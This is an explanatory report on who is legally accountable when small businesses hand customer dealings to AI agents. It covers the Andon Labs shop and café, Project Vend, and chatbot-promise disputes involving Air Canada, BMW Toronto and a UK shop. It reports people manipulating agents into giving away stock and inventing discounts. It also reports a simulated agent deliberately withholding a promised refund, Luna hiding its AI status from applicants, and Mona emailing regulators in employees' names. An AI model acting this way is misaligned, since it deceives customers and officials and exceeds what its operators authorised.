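# Accountability for small businesses that hand customer-facing operations to autonomous AI agents

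## Small businesses run by AI agents: who is involved and how they can be held to account

Small businesses have begun to hand their dealings with customers to AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as quoting a price or sending a refund, without a person approving each one. Online sellers use agents to change orders and refund customers while staff are asleep. A few physical shops have no staff on the premises, and some shops add facial recognition cameras.

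The software can fail in fairly ordinary ways, such as charging the wrong price, promising a discount that the owner never offered, or mistaking an innocent shopper for a banned thief. The loss then falls on the shop, one of its suppliers, or the customer, who often has the least power to do anything about it. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that few US laws or court decisions mention AI agents by name. Who bears the loss therefore depends mostly on older rules on contracts, employees, consumer protection and personal data, plus a handful of newer statutes on AI and biometrics.

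### What an agent does that a till or a chatbot does not

Suppose a customer writes to a shop at 11 p.m. that the milk she bought was sour. A self-checkout till can't help her because it only scans barcodes, looks up prices that someone entered and takes payment. A scripted chatbot matches words in her message to prepared replies and shows her the returns policy. A chatbot built on a language model can write her a new reply, though it may get the policy wrong, and a person still has to issue any refund. An AI agent looks up the purchase, checks the complaint against the shop's refund conditions and sends the money itself.

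The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, makes a similar distinction in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026): traditional automation follows rules fixed in advance, today's chatbots mainly produce replies, and an agent also chooses the next step and carries it out. Riedl and Desai (2025) argue in *AI Agents and the Law* that a system that only produces text does less harm because a person still has to read the output and act on it. That protection is weaker in a shop, where the person acting on the chatbot's answer is the customer, who pays for the wrong thing if the answer is wrong.

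What an agent can do depends on which tools (other programs) it can operate and, separately, on how much it may do before a person steps in. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that the second is a matter of configuration. An agent with access to the refund system can be set to draft refunds for the owner to approve in the morning or to send them at once. Only the agent that sends them at once operates unattended, meaning that it serves customers with no employee present or watching who could stop or correct it at the time.

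Gorgias, a supplier of customer-service software, sells an agent for shops on the e-commerce platform Shopify. According to the company's documentation, *AI Agent Actions*, the agent can cancel an order that has not yet shipped and refund it in full, change a delivery address, remove an item and refund its price, or resend a whole order free of charge if the shopper reports that it arrived damaged. It passes the conversation to staff when a swap would cost the customer more or when the customer wants to swap several items at once. A cancellation in Shopify does not reach the separate software that many warehouses use, so a shop could refund an order and still ship it. Gorgias suggests a time limit on cancellations to prevent this. Another supplier, Commslayer, lets shops cap what the agent gives away. Its *New AI agent actions* lists a maximum percentage, a maximum amount per refund and a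 daily limit.

A firm can hand product recommendations, marketing campaigns and pricing to AI agents, as well as refunds and customer queries. In March 2026 the CMA found that most deployments were still cautious, with agents having limited authority over consumers' affairs and often handing over to human staff.

### Who controls what

A shop that works this way depends on several outside companies, and each of them controls a different piece of what the customer experiences.

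| Party | What it controls | What it usually cannot see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | What she asks for, whether she pays, whether she enrols her face for payment | How the agent arrived at its answer; what happens to an image of her face |
| Small firm | The agent's tools and limits, the shop's policies, the names on any list of banned people | The inside of the model; most of the supplier's testing |
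| Supplier of the agent | The software around the model, the settings on offer, the default safeguards | What each shop tells its customers |
| Model developer | The model's training, updates and terms of use | The individual sale |
| Payment company | Whether a payment goes through, how disputes run, whether the shop can go on taking cards | What the agent promised before the payment |
| Camera supplier | The matching software and its default settings | Why the shop banned a particular person |

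The EU AI Act has its own names for some of these roles. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the amended text, in which a "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer", which is normally the small firm, uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Its findings suggest that deployers have little information to rely on. It describes an agent that a business builds on a supplier's platform as a joint product, in which neither side fully controls or sees the other's contribution. One case study is Breeze, from the business-software company HubSpot. The business fills in templates and decides which actions need approval. Approval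 is required by default, but agents that start automatically, for instance when a record changes, can run without it. The business does not choose the model, which always comes from OpenAI.

The developers of 25 of the 30 agents had published no results of internal safety tests. For four agents, including Breeze, Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop the agent. They worked from public documents and did not test the products, so the agents may well have a stop button that isn't documented. But a shop owner choosing a product reads the same documents and would not find one there either. Suppliers of business platforms also generally leave it to the business to tell customers they are dealing with an AI.

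### Three questions to ask of every case

To hold a business to account for what its AI agent did, a customer needs good answers to three questions: whose act it was, what duty applied, and who can enforce that duty. The answers are largely independent.

Attribution is the legal step that treats what an AI system said or did as the act of the business using it. In the United States, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 provides that a contract is not invalid merely because a computer program made it, so long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Baker McKenzie observes that this wording leaves courts to decide when attribution is right. Under one established test, apparent authority, a business is bound by an agent's promise if the business's own conduct led the customer to reasonably believe that the agent could make it. For example, a shop that puts an AI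 agent behind a button marked "refunds" helps create the belief that the agent can promise them.

A 2025 California law bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to the fault of others. The British regulator, the CMA, tells firms in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it.

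Unlike an employee, an AI agent can't be held liable for money it spends without authority. Riedl and Desai give the example of a human agent who may spend up to $100 on a delivery and spends $150. If the extra spending was beyond the agent's authority, the agent owes the $50. When the agent is software, the business, its supplier or the other party to the deal has to bear that loss.

Even when an AI agent's act is attributed to a business, the business is liable only if the act breaches a duty. That duty may come from a contract, consumer or data protection law, a biometrics statute, or the AI Act's rules for deployers. A shop can usually charge a high price lawfully, however it arrived at the price, but it cannot mislead customers about prices. Comparing every visitor's face with a list of banned people may be unlawful in one place and almost unregulated in another.

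Enforcement takes four main routes:

- In an individual claim, the customer sues for her own loss, often in a small claims court. Some statutes give her a private right of action, which lets her sue under the statute without waiting for a regulator, and some add statutory damages, a fixed sum that she can recover without proving a loss.
- In a class action, one person or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, so that sums too small to justify a lawsuit add up to one that is worth bringing.
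- A regulator can investigate, order changes and in many cases fine the business, whether or not any customer has sued. It also chooses its cases, and a very small shop may never be among them.
- To reverse a card payment, the customer asks the bank that issued her card to take the money back from the shop. The shop can contest this with evidence, and no court is involved.

For a wrong charge of a few dollars, reversing the payment is probably the only route worth a customer's time. It doesn't help someone a camera system has wrongly identified as a thief, because there may be no payment to reverse.

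### Verification and identification by face

Shops use face recognition for two different purposes. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the shared mechanism in *Biometric recognition*, guidance it is reviewing after a change in the law. Software measures a face in an image and stores the measurements as a string of numbers, called a face template. When a camera later captures a face, the software extracts a new set of numbers and computes how similar the two sets are. It reports a match if the similarity reaches a threshold.

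Verification compares a new face with one stored template to confirm that a person is who she claims to be, as passport gates do. Identification compares it with many templates to find out who the person is. A shop does this when it checks visitors against a watchlist, a stored set of faces such as those of people it has banned. The AI Act defines the two separately and has a further category, remote biometric identification, for systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance.

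Paying by face can involve either verification or identification. If the shopper first enters a phone number and the system checks her face against the template stored under that number, that is verification. If she just looks at the camera, the system has to search everyone who has enrolled, which is identification.

Two images of the same face are never exactly alike, so a match is always an estimate. Lowering the match threshold produces more false matches, while raising it makes the system miss more of the people it is meant to recognise. In identification, each face added to the list also increases the chance of a coincidental match. To find ten banned shoppers, the system has to measure the face of everyone who walks in, and under UK law the shop is handling specially protected data about each of them, even when it finds no match.

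### What counts as a small firm, and how many use AI

The AI Act takes its definition of a small firm from a 2003 European Commission recommendation. A micro-enterprise has fewer than 10 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. A medium-sized enterprise has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. In the United States, the Small Business Administration, a federal agency, sets a separate limit for each industry, usually in annual receipts for shops and in staff numbers for manufacturers. Meeting any of these definitions does not automatically exempt a firm from a law, because each law sets its own size threshold or has none.

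The smallest American firms now use AI about as much as slightly larger ones, but much less than the largest. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) averaged six rounds of the bureau's business survey up to October 2026. Of firms with one to four employees, 23.3% had used AI in some business function in the previous two weeks, slightly more than among firms with five to 19, compared with 40.7% of firms with 250 or more. Use was lower in retail, at around 14% in the spring, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In the EU, about 20% of enterprises used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to official statistics reported in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025), but that survey excludes firms with fewer than ten employees.

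These figures count any use of AI, including drafting advertisements. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 66% of the firms that used AI used it only to assist people in their tasks. Businesses that let AI agents deal with customers unsupervised must be a much smaller group, and none of these surveys measures it.

### The example shop

An invented shop makes it easier to compare duties and penalties in numbers. It has four employees and an annual turnover of 600,000, in dollars, pounds or euros depending on which law is being discussed. Over a year, 2,000 different people make a total of 40,000 visits, about 110 a day, and spend an average of 15 per visit. In the EU, the shop would be a micro-enterprise.

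An AI agent answers customers, sets prices, takes payments and issues refunds, with no employee on site. Cameras compare every visitor with a watchlist, and shoppers can enrol to pay by face.

Small error rates add up in such a shop. If the cameras raised a false alarm on one visit in a thousand, the system would mistake an innocent person for a banned one 40 times a year, with nobody there to notice. If the agent overcharged on one visit in a hundred, 400 sales a year would be wrong, each by an amount hardly anyone would sue over. A defect in how the shop obtains consent for face recognition could affect all 2,000 visitors at once.

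No documented case appears to combine all of the example shop's features. A shop that the company VenHub opened at Union Station in Los Angeles is among the closest in physical form. *AI Revives Autonomous Microstores as Inventory Agents Cut Costs*, published by PYMNTS, describes round-the-clock unattended operation with camera-based checkout, robots that fetch the goods and agents that manage the stock. It doesn't describe face recognition or an agent with control over prices or refunds. An AI agent does run the business at Andon Market in San Francisco. Each of the following cases has some of the example shop's features, though several involve far larger companies.

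## A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm run by AI agents

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI systems behave when they act on their own, opened two small businesses and put an AI agent in charge of each. An agent called Luna runs Andon Market in San Francisco, which sells books, candles, prints and games. Another, called Mona, runs Andon Café in Stockholm, which serves coffee and sandwiches. Unlike the example shop, both have human staff on the premises, but the agents write to suppliers, officials and job applicants by themselves. Andon Labs has published accounts of much of what went wrong.

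### The vending machines that came first

Andon Labs began with Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending-machine business for a year. The company wanted to know when an AI system could acquire money and other resources in the real world by itself. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), this was the dangerous capability that worried the company most.

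Andon Labs then asked Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to let it put a real machine in Anthropic's office. The trial became Project Vend, and the agent was called Claudius. By August 2025, seven such machines were in the offices of AI and related companies. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and people from Andon Labs restocked the machines for a fee, as Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains.

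Anthropic reported that customers talked Claudius into giving them numerous discount codes over Slack, a workplace messaging service, and that it let other people use those discounts to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point, but Anthropic said the agent did not reliably learn from such mistakes.

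Wall Street Journal reporters exploited this weakness in a similar machine in their newsroom, manipulating the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Saporiti writes in *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence* that the gifts included a PlayStation 5.

In all these cases the business lost money and the customers had nothing to complain about. But in a later run of the simulation, which Andon Labs reported in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to make as much money as it could, and it promised a simulated customer a refund and then deliberately didn't pay it. A real customer might well believe the promise and stop asking for the money, and the owner would then never receive a complaint. To catch this, someone has to compare what the agent promised with what left the bank account.

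The agents did get better at making money. By the end of 2025 the best models could run a vending machine at a profit, according to technews. It's hard to say why, because the second phase of Project Vend introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles all at once. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that nobody can isolate the effect of any one change. A shop owner therefore can't use the results to choose between a better model and tighter refund limits.

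### What the agents control and what the staff do

Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 to start the shop, a company card and internet access. The only instruction was to open a store and run it profitably. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It oversees the shop through security cameras, and nobody has reported that they use face recognition. Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that Luna and its subordinate agents can also use the shop's bank account and bookkeeping, and that Luna is instructed to work round the clock and make decisions on its own.

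The model that runs Luna has changed. In August 2026 it was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a photograph published in December with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows the name of a much newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, on the shop's tablet.

*On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website written in Luna's voice, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or a strategic choice is unclear. An agent's description of its own independence isn't strong evidence, and a clerk at the shop gave a different account. He told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, in remarks that Slashdot reproduces, that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores an instruction to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor empty. Luna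 has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover for a loose coaster in photographs and asked him to remove it.

Staff have also overruled Luna on price tags. Luna would have had none, so that customers would have to phone it to ask for a price. The employees put tags on the goods anyway, though Luna still set the prices. One book, Richard Rhodes' *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, was on sale for $48 with a label underneath giving the regular price as $25.

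Payment goes through the agent. When a reporter from the news site SFGate tried to buy a can of Olipop, a brand of soda, the clerk was not allowed to sell it and sent him to a telephone to speak to Luna. Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. After he corrected it, Luna entered the sale and he tapped his card. He noticed the error because he was discussing a single can, and it would be easier to miss in a basket of ten items.

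The café started with less money. Mona had $21,000 and instructions to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). It arranged electricity and internet and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the job offers, according to Fortune (2026). The baristas prepare food and drink and receive Mona's instructions over Slack. *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that Mona ran on Google's Gemini in late April 2026.

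Neither business has made a profit. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks. That is roughly 3,100 kronor a day. By November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

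| | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | $100,000 | $21,000 |
| Early sales | About $25,000 from 800 items in four months (Schäfer) | $5,700 in the first few weeks (Landymore) |
| Cost of running the AI | About $26,000 in four months (Schäfer) | Often as much as the day's takings (Tuutti) |
| Budget used | About $38,000 in four months (Schäfer) | More than $16,000 in the first few weeks (Landymore) |

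The shop's AI alone cost more than its customers spent. These losses matter for accountability mainly because a business without money can't pay a claim, but Andon Labs backs both businesses.

### Who is legally responsible

Andon Market's website calls the shop "San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique" and carries a motto signed "Luna, Owner". Neither claim can be legally true, because software can't own a business. Andon Labs took the three-year lease, as blooloop's *Andon Market* confirms. The company also employs the staff, with guaranteed pay, and has said that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

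The arrangement in Stockholm is similar. In a post quoted by lukaspetersson in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, Andon Labs says it signed the lease at Norrbackagatan 48 and then gave the premises to Mona, the AI agent. The operating company appears to be Vectorview AB, a Swedish limited company. A customer with a complaint in either city therefore has a company to pursue, but may have to work out which one. According to Business Today (2026), most visitors to the café don't know that its manager is software.

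Sweden's usual electronic identification, BankID, put one practical limit on the agent, Mona. A bank issues BankID to an individual, who uses it to log in and sign, so Mona can't hold one. It could still apply for an outdoor seating permit because the police website for those permits didn't require BankID. BankID was presumably designed to prevent fraud, but when a website requires it, a person has to approve the step, and there is a record of who did.

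### Mistakes that reached other people

Luna's first known lapse affected job applicants. It did not tell them it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. Those applicants gave their time without knowing that an AI would be managing them. It is unclear when they found out, or whether anyone at Andon Labs told them. Andon Labs limited the harm by being the employer, a protection that applicants to an ordinary AI-run shop could not count on.

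Luna also made claims about itself that could not be true. It emailed a neighbouring business that it would "be happy to come by the studio to discuss", though it had no means of visiting. Banapana (2026) says the founders found this charming. The neighbour lost a few minutes at most, but a customer would lose more from a similar false claim about stock or delivery.

Mona's emails to city regulators were more serious. PYMNTS reported that it sent them in the names of two employees. A human employee who did this to a colleague might be fired. The two employees bore the risk, because an official reading the emails would assume they had written them. It's unclear whether anyone told the regulators that Mona had.

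Mona submitted a seating permit application with a sketch it had generated of a street it had never seen. The police, who had the extra work of catching the mistake, sent the application back for revision and later granted the permit.

Mona's ordering mistakes affected both suppliers and staff. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 gloves and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes. When it noticed a mistake, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. On other days it ordered bread too late, and the baristas took sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Once an old order dropped out of the window,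 Mona could no longer take it into account. Andon Labs paid for the surplus goods, and the staff put some of them on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

The software developer Willison (2026) objected on his blog that it is unethical to run experiments that take time from people who never agreed to take part. He wants a human to approve any outgoing action that affects others. His rule would probably have stopped the sketch and the emails in employees' names, but it would also remove much of the reason for having an agent, particularly in a firm with four employees. A narrower rule might catch most of the serious cases. It would require a person to approve anything sent to a public authority or under a real person's name, and any order above a set amount.

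### The dismissal in August

In August 2026 Andon Market dismissed a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Headlines called this the first time an AI had fired a human. According to Stan's description of the conversation logs, the AI, Luna, played a smaller part. Luna had written an attendance policy months before and lost track of it. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action under the employment contract. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended parting ways, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

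SFGate reported that the worker was also dismissed for leaving their post during shifts and charging snacks to the store's card. Andon Labs bore the cost of the lateness, and presumably of the snacks, until the dismissal. The company, not the agent, corrected the problem. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner, and he rejected the idea that the experiment showed AI to be more ruthless.

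He may be right about ruthlessness, but an agent that forgets a policy isn't being kind. An agent that loses track of its attendance rules could also lose track of its refund rules, and might then pay one customer and refuse the next for no reason the owner could give. Petersson told Fortune that the businesses have no human "decision-makers", which is hard to reconcile with a dismissal that people at his company prompted, reviewed and carried out. Legally, the dismissal was the employer's decision from start to finish.

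### How much staffed and subsidised experiments can tell

Critics doubt these are real businesses. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in Andon Market beyond marketing for the start-up behind it. The SFGate reporter thought the experiment was badly designed because people still had to approve whatever Luna "decided".

The objection is reasonable about the finances. Few ordinary owners would keep a shop open if its software cost more than its sales brought in, and few small firms would let an agent start a business from nothing. But the harm seen so far may understate what an unattended shop would cause, because employees kept some of the agents' errors from reaching customers. Baristas stopped the eggs from going into the oven, and clerks put up the price tags. Some of the worst failures, though, involved older models,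 and a newsroom full of reporters trying to trick a vending machine is a harder test than most shops face.

In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, also from Andon Labs, AI agents think up their own online businesses and try to make a profit. The 15 businesses listed in December 2026 had together made 12 sales and lost about $2,700. They had too few customers to show much about how agents treat customers.

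Agents may do better with a business that already has customers. Skyfall AI, another start-up, bought three businesses and had its agent Steve-001 run them. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that monthly revenue at one of them grew by 127.7%, while another was still 3% below its level at purchase. Three businesses are a very small sample, and these figures show revenue rather than profit. But a small firm that adopts an agent resembles these three more than Andon Market, because it has existing customers who could be overcharged or misled from the first day.

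### Pion: handing the same tools to other owners

In September 2026 Andon Labs announced a research preview of Pion, the platform it uses to run its own businesses, with a waiting list for other people who want to use it. The company calls Pion an agent "designed to run any company fully autonomously". An owner can hand over an existing business or an idea for one, and Pion's agents get email, a telephone, banking, a web browser and a secure computing environment. Andon Labs says it wants to see many more experiments, in more industries, than it could run itself.

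According to technews, the company accepts that large numbers of unsupervised autonomous businesses could cause more accidents, and argues that strong automated monitoring has to come first. Monitoring may well catch a strange order or a run of unpaid refunds, but it doesn't determine who pays for the problems it misses.

With Andon Market and the café, that question hardly arises, because one company builds the agent, signs the lease, employs the staff and covers the losses. Pion separates these roles, making the business owner the deployer and Andon Labs a supplier. The owner would normally hold the lease and the bank account, employ the staff, and pay for the agent's mistakes unless the contract required Andon Labs to cover some of the cost.

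## When a chatbot makes a promise: Air Canada, BMW Toronto and a small online shop

When an agent makes a mistake, the first question is whether the customer is owed anything, and the second is whether the business owner or the supplier pays. When the mistake is a false promise, most lawyers start from a Canadian small claim against Air Canada over a funeral flight, which the American law firm Revision Legal calls the most widely cited illustration of chatbot liability. Two disputes in 2026, at a small British online shop and a BMW dealership in Toronto, raised harder questions, but no judge ruled on either.

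### A bereavement fare from Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept claims after travel.

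Moffatt bought a ticket for 794.98 Canadian dollars (CAD), bought a return ticket five days later for CAD 845.38, and applied for the refund the next day. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline refused the refund but offered a CAD 200 goodwill coupon.

British Columbia's online tribunal for small claims heard the case. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt, who had no lawyer, had not used the term. It is a tort, a civil wrong that doesn't depend on a contract, and it has five elements:

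1. The business owed the customer a duty of care. Rivers found one in the ordinary relationship between a service provider and a consumer.
2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own policy page.
3. The business made it negligently. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.
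4. The customer reasonably relied on it. Moffatt had no way of knowing which page was right.
5. The reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Air Canada may never have explicitly made the argument the case is famous for. The airline said it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and gave no reason. Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called it "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the website. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, reproduces a BBC report that attributes the "separate legal entity" phrase to the airline. The airline's actual claim is even odder, since companies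 are routinely held liable for what their human agents tell customers.

Rivers awarded Moffatt CAD 812.02, made up of CAD 650.88 in damages, CAD 36.14 in interest and CAD 125 in tribunal fees. The damages gave Moffatt roughly what the chatbot had promised. Rivers calculated them by comparing what Moffatt had paid with what the flights would have cost at a bereavement fare of CAD 380 each way, the figure an Air Canada employee had given by phone. He made two CAD 10 errors, both in the airline's favour, and on his own figures the damages should have been CAD 670.88.

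The decision carries little weight as a precedent, and no other court has to follow it. The tribunal handles claims of up to CAD 5,000, according to Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, and Law360 Canada's *Air Canada’s Chatbot case* describes the tribunal as equivalent to Ontario's Small Claims Court. The Supreme Court of British Columbia can also review the tribunal's decisions, as its decision in *Air Passenger Rights v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2025) illustrates.

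Air Canada also defended itself badly. An employee represented it, and it provided no information about how the chatbot worked. It relied on contract terms but never put them in evidence, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. He didn't have to decide whether good terms would have protected the airline if it had produced them.

### An 80% discount on an £8,000 order

The only source for the British dispute is the shop owner's account, posted anonymously in February 2026 on a Reddit forum for legal advice.

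The owner wrote that the chatbot answered questions between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m., when he was away, and had worked well for more than six months. It could also register orders and collect contact details, according to the Ukrainian news site dev.ua. Then one customer spent about an hour getting it to demonstrate its skill with percentages, first in general and then as discounts on a hypothetical order, and acted impressed. The chatbot offered him 25% off, later raised that to 80%, and made up a discount code.

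The shop's ordering system did not accept the code. Hinojosa recounts in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that the customer paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 anyway and typed the code into the comments. When the owner cancelled the order, returned the deposit and explained that the code was invalid, the customer threatened to sue.

If £8,000 was the price before the discount, honouring the code would have cost the owner £6,400. For the example shop, that is more than 1% of a year's turnover, or the takings from about 430 average visits.

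### Quinn's offer for a used BMW

Zack Giacomelli bought a 2021 BMW X3 from BMW Toronto in 2023. When he later faced a large repair bill, he asked whether the dealership would buy the car back. The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* reports that he received texts from "Quinn", who asked about the car and offered CAD 27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his loan. Carscoops reports that he never knew he was negotiating with AI.

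Soon afterwards a salesperson phoned to withdraw the offer, explained that Quinn was a chatbot, and said the dealership would pay at most CAD 20,000. Giacomelli went to the broadcaster CBC, and after CBC called, the dealership reinstated the offer. Its sales manager said a human employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the loan balance as the price the dealership would pay.

Todd Phillips, who edits a magazine for Canadian car dealers, wrote in *It's okay to stub your toe* (Canadian Auto Dealer, 2026) that a chatbot can book appointments with little oversight, but a person should approve any binding offer to buy. He added that human managers overpay for used cars all the time. When they do, the dealership normally takes the loss.

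### Attribution when the law sees a tool

Hinojosa argues that courts should hold firms to their chatbots' promises under apparent authority, which rests on what the firm led the customer to believe. The firm chose the chatbot, gave it an official role and can monitor it, while the customer can't tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one.

In agency law, an agent has to be a person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law on electronic contracts by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, does the same. It uses the term "electronic agent", but the official comments explain that this means a tool, and that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results because the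 tool has no will of its own.

Courts therefore tend to skip agency law and treat the machine's output as the firm's own act. A US federal appeals court did so in 1972 in *State Farm v. Bockhorst*, holding an insurer to a lapsed policy that its computer had reinstated in error. Rivers did much the same by describing the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website.

Treating a chatbot's words as the firm's own can be harder on the firm than agency law would be. A customer who relies on apparent authority normally has to prove that she reasonably believed the agent had authority. If the words are the firm's own, the customer doesn't have to prove anything about authority, and the firm has to prove that it made a mistake she should have noticed.

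The 1999 drafters saw a possible weakness in the tool theory. It assumes that a program stays within its preset instructions, but they thought programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They left that problem to the courts. A chatbot that makes up a discount code comes fairly close to what they described. But a firm gains little by arguing this, because even if the chatbot is no longer a tool, it has no money and can't be sued.

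English law is moving in the same direction. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers, published a statement on liability for harm caused by AI. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the statement is not legally binding. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, a business may be liable for a chatbot's false statement if it adopted, authorised or "held out" the output. Much as with apparent authority, liability is more likely where the business presents the chatbot as communicating on its behalf, according to the law firm Freshfields.

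The statement would not have helped the customer with the 80% code much. Damages for a false statement compensate for a loss, and he had his deposit back. He needed a contract to get the goods at a fifth of the price, and CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that the taskforce had left contract formation out of its scope.

### What the customer could reasonably believe

His contract claim looks weak. The chatbot was on the shop's own site and could register orders, which helps him. But he spent an hour persuading it, and the ordering system rejected the code when he tried it, so by then he had good reason to doubt that the shop was offering 80% off. The chatbot was like a shop assistant who can look up a price but needs a manager to change it. A customer who sees the till reject that assistant's discount can't easily say he thought it was agreed.

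Under contract law, a customer also cannot take advantage of a seller's mistake that they knew about or should have noticed. In the English case *Hartog v. Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound when the parties had been negotiating per piece, which made the skins about two-thirds cheaper. The court did not hold the seller to that price, because the buyer must have realised it was a mistake. An 80% discount from a small shop is at least as suspicious. The result might well be different if the chatbot had offered 15% unprompted, since shops offer discounts of that size every day.

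It's less obvious whose mistake it was. The owner was away and had no belief about the discount, and the chatbot arguably can't have one. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a related problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), where programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the code, and it let the trades stand. That test works for a program that follows fixed rules, but the owner of a chatbot did not write its replies and can't predict them, so a court would probably ask what he had meant to let it offer.

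Giacomelli had a much better case for apparent authority. The texts came from the dealership that had sold him the car and had it in the workshop, and they ended with an appointment. The offer was high, about 36% above the dealership's valuation, but a private seller may not know what a dealer would pay. He had not coaxed the chatbot into making it. The offer also appeared to come from a salesperson, according to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*.

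It was unclear whether he and the dealership had agreed on a price. He liked the first offer but asked for CAD 28,000, and Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested that he come in to "lock in today at 3:30", according to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*. In contract law, a counteroffer normally ends the original offer. A court could have found a contract at CAD 28,000 if it read Quinn's reply as an acceptance, or no contract if it didn't. The CAD 27,162.79 that the dealership agreed to pay is the hardest figure to justify legally. A lawyer consulted by CBC thought it was reasonable, given the appointment, to believe they had an agreement.

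An American case reported by Moneywise is simpler. A Utah homeowner named Brown, whose air conditioner had broken, asked his warranty company's chatbot for the maximum payout of $3,000 so that he could buy a replacement himself. The chatbot agreed and confirmed the amount, but the money never came. Brown had asked for something the company offered, through the channel it gave him, so it is hard to see what should have made him suspicious.

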